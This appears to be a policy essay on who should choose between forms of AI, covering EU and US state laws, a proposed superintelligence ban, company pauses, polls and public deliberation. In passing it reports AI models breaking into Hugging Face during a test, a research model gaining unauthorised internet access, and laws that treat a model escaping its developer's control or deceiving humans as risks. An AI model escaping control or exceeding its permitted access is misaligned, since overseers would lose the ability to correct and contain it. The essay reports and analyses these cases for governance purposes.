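| Scientist AI | Plausible, but nobody has shown it | Perhaps as a guard for agents; doubtful as a replacement | Money for a full-scale trial, or a rule that agents need an independent monitor |
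| Specialist models | Yes in single fields; unproven as a "society" | Yes, where special data matter, as in weather | Shared data and maps of expert knowledge |
| Tools for workers | Yes, and companies sell them now | Yes, while people improve the result or errors are very costly | Liability rules, public purchasing and equal taxes on labour and software |

A Scientist AI or a network of specialist models might need only temporary public support, since each would have its own methods to improve. Germany could stop guaranteeing high prices for power from new solar panels once the panels were cheap, because solar power had improved faster than its rivals. One large public trial of either approach could show whether its costs were falling fast enough to justify another trial.

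Tools for workers are unlikely to catch up with agents in this way. Both usually run on the same general models, so improvements to the tool also improve the agent, and only the agent avoids the delay and expense of a human decision. If a country wants doctors to make diagnoses after AI can do it better alone, it will have to require this by law or pay for it. The country will give up more by doing so as the AI improves, partly because doctors will miss diagnoses the AI would have made. Some countries may still think it worthwhile to keep people in charge of courts, armies or the care of children, but they could not expect the market to pay for it later.

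## Legitimate authority: who decides now and who should

If a country requires doctors to make diagnoses that AI could make better, some patients will be worse off, and they can fairly ask who had the right to decide that. People who lose their jobs to autonomous agents can ask the same about the decision to allow the agents. As of December 2026, developers make most of these decisions. Legislators in Europe and the United States have told them to publish, report and reduce certain risks, but not which AI paradigm to pursue.

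### What the laws require

The European Union has the broadest AI law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to it, describes rules for "specific uses of AI" at four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, since this month, AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Sorting job applications counts as high-risk, and employers who do it will face the same rules whether they use a small specialised model or a general agent. Those rules have been delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay came with the Act's first substantive amendment.

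The Act also covers general-purpose models. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office can also order a model off the market, according to an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Officials can stop a particular model that breaks the rules, but they cannot decide that Europe would be better off with tool AI.

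Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models, meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

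New York nearly went further. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version of the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators removed that ban in March 2026, before it took effect. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

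In July, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check each year whether it follows its own framework. A company could pass this audit while building superintelligence if its framework allowed it.

| Law | What large developers must do | Maximum fine on them | Does it refuse a form of AI? |
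|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reduce serious risks from general models, and answer officials' questions | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but it bans nine practices |
| California | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same; report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No, since the amendment |
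| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

These laws regulate risk and disclosure. They favour specialised AI very slightly, because the state laws apply only to models that developers "designed for generality of output". A protein model of the same size would be exempt. But a company that spends billions of dollars on a general model is very unlikely to abandon it because of a reporting requirement.

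Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare.

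### A bill to refuse superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

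The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. A strict official might find some of them in models already on sale, so the bill could cover much more than its name suggests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

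President Trump took the opposite view at the United Nations that week, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even some people who fear superintelligence had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. That makes some federal law more likely, but the president can veto bills, and many Democrats prefer milder rules.

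### What companies decide for themselves

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results. Both pauses affected the pace of development, while OpenAI's later changes have more to do with the form of its AI. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its leading models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make training safer, but the product is still a general model that can work as an autonomous agent. No American law required OpenAI to get anyone's agreement before it resumed training.

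Microsoft has come closer to choosing a paradigm. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and it would have to fail at a task rather than circumvent a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code would rule out an agent that resists its owner, but an obedient agent could still replace a whole department. A company can also rewrite its code of conduct if it loses customers to less restrained rivals.

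Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins with the company's aim "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone". If Meta succeeds, its executives will have chosen a form of AI for billions of people, most of whom own no shares in Meta and cannot vote in the country that regulates it. Anyone who refuses to buy the product will still have to live among people who use it.

### What senators thought they could do

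Legislators may have left these choices to companies partly because they thought they had no alternative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it to protect American values.

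Industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators repeated them, often with fewer qualifications. William Dally of Nvidia told the subcommittee that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach points out that Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew experts had called for a pause.

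Blumenthal's reason is odd for a legislator, since Congress can write the missing rules. But his remark was a forecast, and so far it has been correct. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general models to get a licence from an independent body. He seems to have considered a pause unrealistic because he believed in inevitability, but he still thought regulation was possible.

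Leach's method can show which ideas were common in the room, but not how much they influenced the law. She quotes representative passages instead of counting how often each idea came up, and she gives the number of witnesses she included as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Booker's remark came before Dally's, so he may have picked up the idea elsewhere or thought of it himself.

Christina Montgomery of IBM testified in favor of rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Several governments have since passed laws of this kind, though European officials had already built their draft around uses in 2021. A legislator who agrees to regulate only uses gives up the choice between paradigms before considering any of them.

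Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that opponents of the industry also narrow the options. They compare a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster growth and a statement by critics of AI's present harms. They say each group treats AI's course as largely fixed, and so leads policymakers towards central control, deregulation or despair. Their evidence only partly supports this. The institute wants governments to halt AI, which assumes that they can, and the critics explicitly defend refusing harmful systems.

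### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions were met:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

The signatories, many of whom agree on little else, included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

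Under the statement's conditions, neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban alone, because a legitimate decision needs both technical judgment and public consent. Scientists can judge whether a system is controllable, but the right to decide whether people should live with it belongs to the public as a whole. Without the scientists' judgment, the public could vote for a system that nobody can control.

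Dean Ball, who had recently advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It does not specify who would measure the consensus, how broad it must be, or which public has to agree. It also leaves open what would happen if Americans approved of superintelligence and Indians did not. Scientists might also be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built one. The ban would then either last forever or need an exception for some trusted laboratory, which would have a monopoly.

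Supporters can answer that a short statement is meant to set a direction and leave the details to lawmakers, as early calls to ban nuclear tests did. They have more trouble with the objection that the statement requires public support to lift the ban but not to impose it. The best defence is that people could later lift a mistaken ban, though not without some loss, but might be unable to undo a mistaken decision to build superintelligence.

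### What the public says

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its statement. In the poll, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions and people who would never accept it. Few respondents are likely to object to waiting for proof of safety when the question mentions no downside.

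In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. About 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and 38 percent felt both equally. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

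These polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution, but weak evidence about which paradigm they want, because the questions are about pace, rules and feelings. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might still want an autonomous agent to do their taxes. Pollsters would learn more by describing an agent and an adviser for the same job, giving the price and error rate of each, and asking which one a hospital should use.

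### Who could decide

Any institution that chose between AI paradigms would need the consent of the people affected, enough competence to understand the choice, the power to enforce it, and a way to revise it.

| Decider | Consent | Competence | Enforcement | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong at home, none abroad | Weak without expert help | Strong at home | Good, because a later majority can repeal the law |
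| Citizens' assembly | Fair: a cross-section of the public, but unelected | Fair after good briefings | None of its own | Good, if somebody convenes another |
| Expert body | Weak, unless elected politicians appoint and can remove it | Strong on risks, ordinary on values | Depends on the law behind it | Fair, though experts may defend their earlier advice |
| Treaty | Indirect, through governments | Depends on its inspectors | Weak against a great power | Slow to amend |
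| Company | Customers and shareholders only | Strong, but with a financial interest | Strong over itself, none over rivals | Fast, in either direction |

Companies are the most competent to decide, which is probably why legislators rely on them. But they have little basis for claiming that people outside the company consent to their decisions, and they cannot acquire an electorate to provide that consent. Their lead in competence is also partly a result of the present arrangement, and governments could narrow it by hiring more evaluators.

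The other bodies can make up for one another's weaknesses. Ireland combined several of them to settle its dispute over abortion. In 2016 and 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters approved the change. The assembly's recommendations were not binding, but they helped politicians face a question they had avoided for decades. A similar assembly could consider whether courts or schools should use autonomous agents. It would be less useful for judging whether a particular model can escape its developer's control, and a referendum in a small country could not bind a laboratory in California.

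A few large jurisdictions can influence developers well beyond their borders. Dougherty (2026) reports an estimate by lawmakers that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. That share makes the three states' laws more effective, but it also weakens their claim to consent, because the laws affect people in states like Ohio who cannot vote in any of the three. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Congress has the better claim to speak for the whole country, but the public would be worse off if Congress overrode the states' rules and wrote none of its own.

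### An experiment in public input

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI could help more people take part in such decisions. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. They asked 746 people to help divide a budget between priorities for AI safety, and each person tried three methods:

- joining a text discussion with four AI agents, each of which played a member of the public;
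- telling an AI agent their views and letting it speak for them in the discussion;
- telling their views to one AI model, which then wrote the policy alone.

Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they preferred an agent to the single model. On a scale where the single model scores 0 and direct discussion scores 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. Participants also changed their views on policy, more so when they took part directly.

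The exercise had a clear effect on participants, but it did not let them make a public decision. Each participant also talked with simulated people rather than actual neighbours, and satisfaction with a discussion in which nobody else has anything at stake may not carry over to a real dispute. An earlier experiment gave participants more influence. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot and trained a model on the results, although it had already decided to build a chatbot.

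Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which AI agents played every participant. An agent won more for its side if it was told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and if it spoke later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those running on four rival models. In a real consultation, people with better software or more aggressive instructions could therefore get more than their share, much as people with better lawyers do now. The organisers could limit this by giving everyone the same model and the same number of words, but then they would control the rules of the debate.

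### The Conditioners

Even a decision with broad support may wrong people who are not yet alive to object. The writer C.S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. In his view, a generation that can shape its descendants weakens them by making choices they would otherwise have made for themselves. If one generation gained complete control over human nature, its rulers would be "Conditioners" who "really can cut out posterity in what shape they please". They would have set aside inherited morality as just another thing to engineer, leaving only their own impulses to guide them.

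Applied to AI, the objection is that a society that deliberately chose its paradigm would impose its values on later generations. This is a serious objection to any plan for permanent control, including some versions of the Choice Transition, in which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to last. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not assume a ruling minority, and people who steer could aim to leave their descendants free. Lewis himself distinguished teaching from conditioning, and compared good teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly.

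The objection also applies to societies that do not choose. If competition produces a superintelligence that nobody can control, later generations will be just as bound by it, even though nobody chose that outcome. Refusing a form of AI usually leaves them more options than allowing it. For example, a later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The people who most resemble Lewis's Conditioners today may be those who decide what values a chatbot should have, since children will grow up asking it for advice.

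### Concentrated power

A body that can refuse forms of AI has power that somebody may misuse. A department that approves every advanced model could favour the president's friends, or set rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that people must keep authority over the purposes of AI, and that this authority must be accountable to those it affects. His proposals mostly concern institutions made up of AI agents, such as a scientific journal that agents write and review. They include recorded reasons for each decision and independent appeals, which would suit a human regulator just as well. He warns that appeals can repeat the original bias if the people who hear them are not truly independent.

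Inaction can also be a sign that somebody has captured the government. When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. He was describing his political rivals, but a weak regulator does leave power with whoever already has it, here a handful of companies. A regulator that forbids a short list of AI abilities, publishes its reasons and has a mandate that expires would be less dangerous than one that could license every use of AI.

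### When societies disagree

Societies can often choose differently without harming one another. If France keeps human judges and Estonia does not, each can see how the other's choice works out. Separate choices stop working when one country's AI endangers other countries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, Europeans would suffer from a decision they had no part in.

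A global agreement would give more people a say, but governments disagree about whether to have one. The EU is pressing for a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Trump has denounced a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. The United States and China could do a great deal by themselves, since their companies train most of the leading models. But they have only about 1.75 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, so a deal between them would exclude almost four-fifths of humanity. The people excluded might also want something different. A country with few doctors could gain far more from autonomous medical AI than a rich one, and would have good reason to resent a ban that suited richer countries.

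Waiting for everyone's consent would let the government that most wanted to continue development veto any agreement. A limited agreement between the countries that can build superintelligence would be easier to defend if it covered only dangers that cross borders, let other countries join, and shared the benefits of safer AI with them. It would still fall well short of worldwide consent, but it would have more consent than the companies that would otherwise decide.

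### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to decide. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

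Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

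Leaders at all three companies publicly support human control, but they are also competitors, and Altman's company still aims to build AGI. It is hard to see how people would stay in charge of an economy where autonomous systems did most of the work unless somebody designed institutions for that purpose.

Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car and for running a country, but many decisions fall in between. Granting bail, ranking patients for surgery and checking benefit claims are all tasks, and an AI that did all of them would be doing much of what a government does. A country could reach that point through hundreds of separate purchases, without ever voting on whether AI should have that much responsibility.

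Democracies already delegate some decisions, such as setting interest rates, to officials whom voters cannot remove directly. Most people accept this because a legislature can change the central bank's mandate or abolish the bank. A public could consent to AI judges on the same terms if it kept enough trained human judges to take the work back. It could not consent on those terms to a superintelligence that nobody could overrule, because it would be giving up its own right to reconsider and that of later generations.
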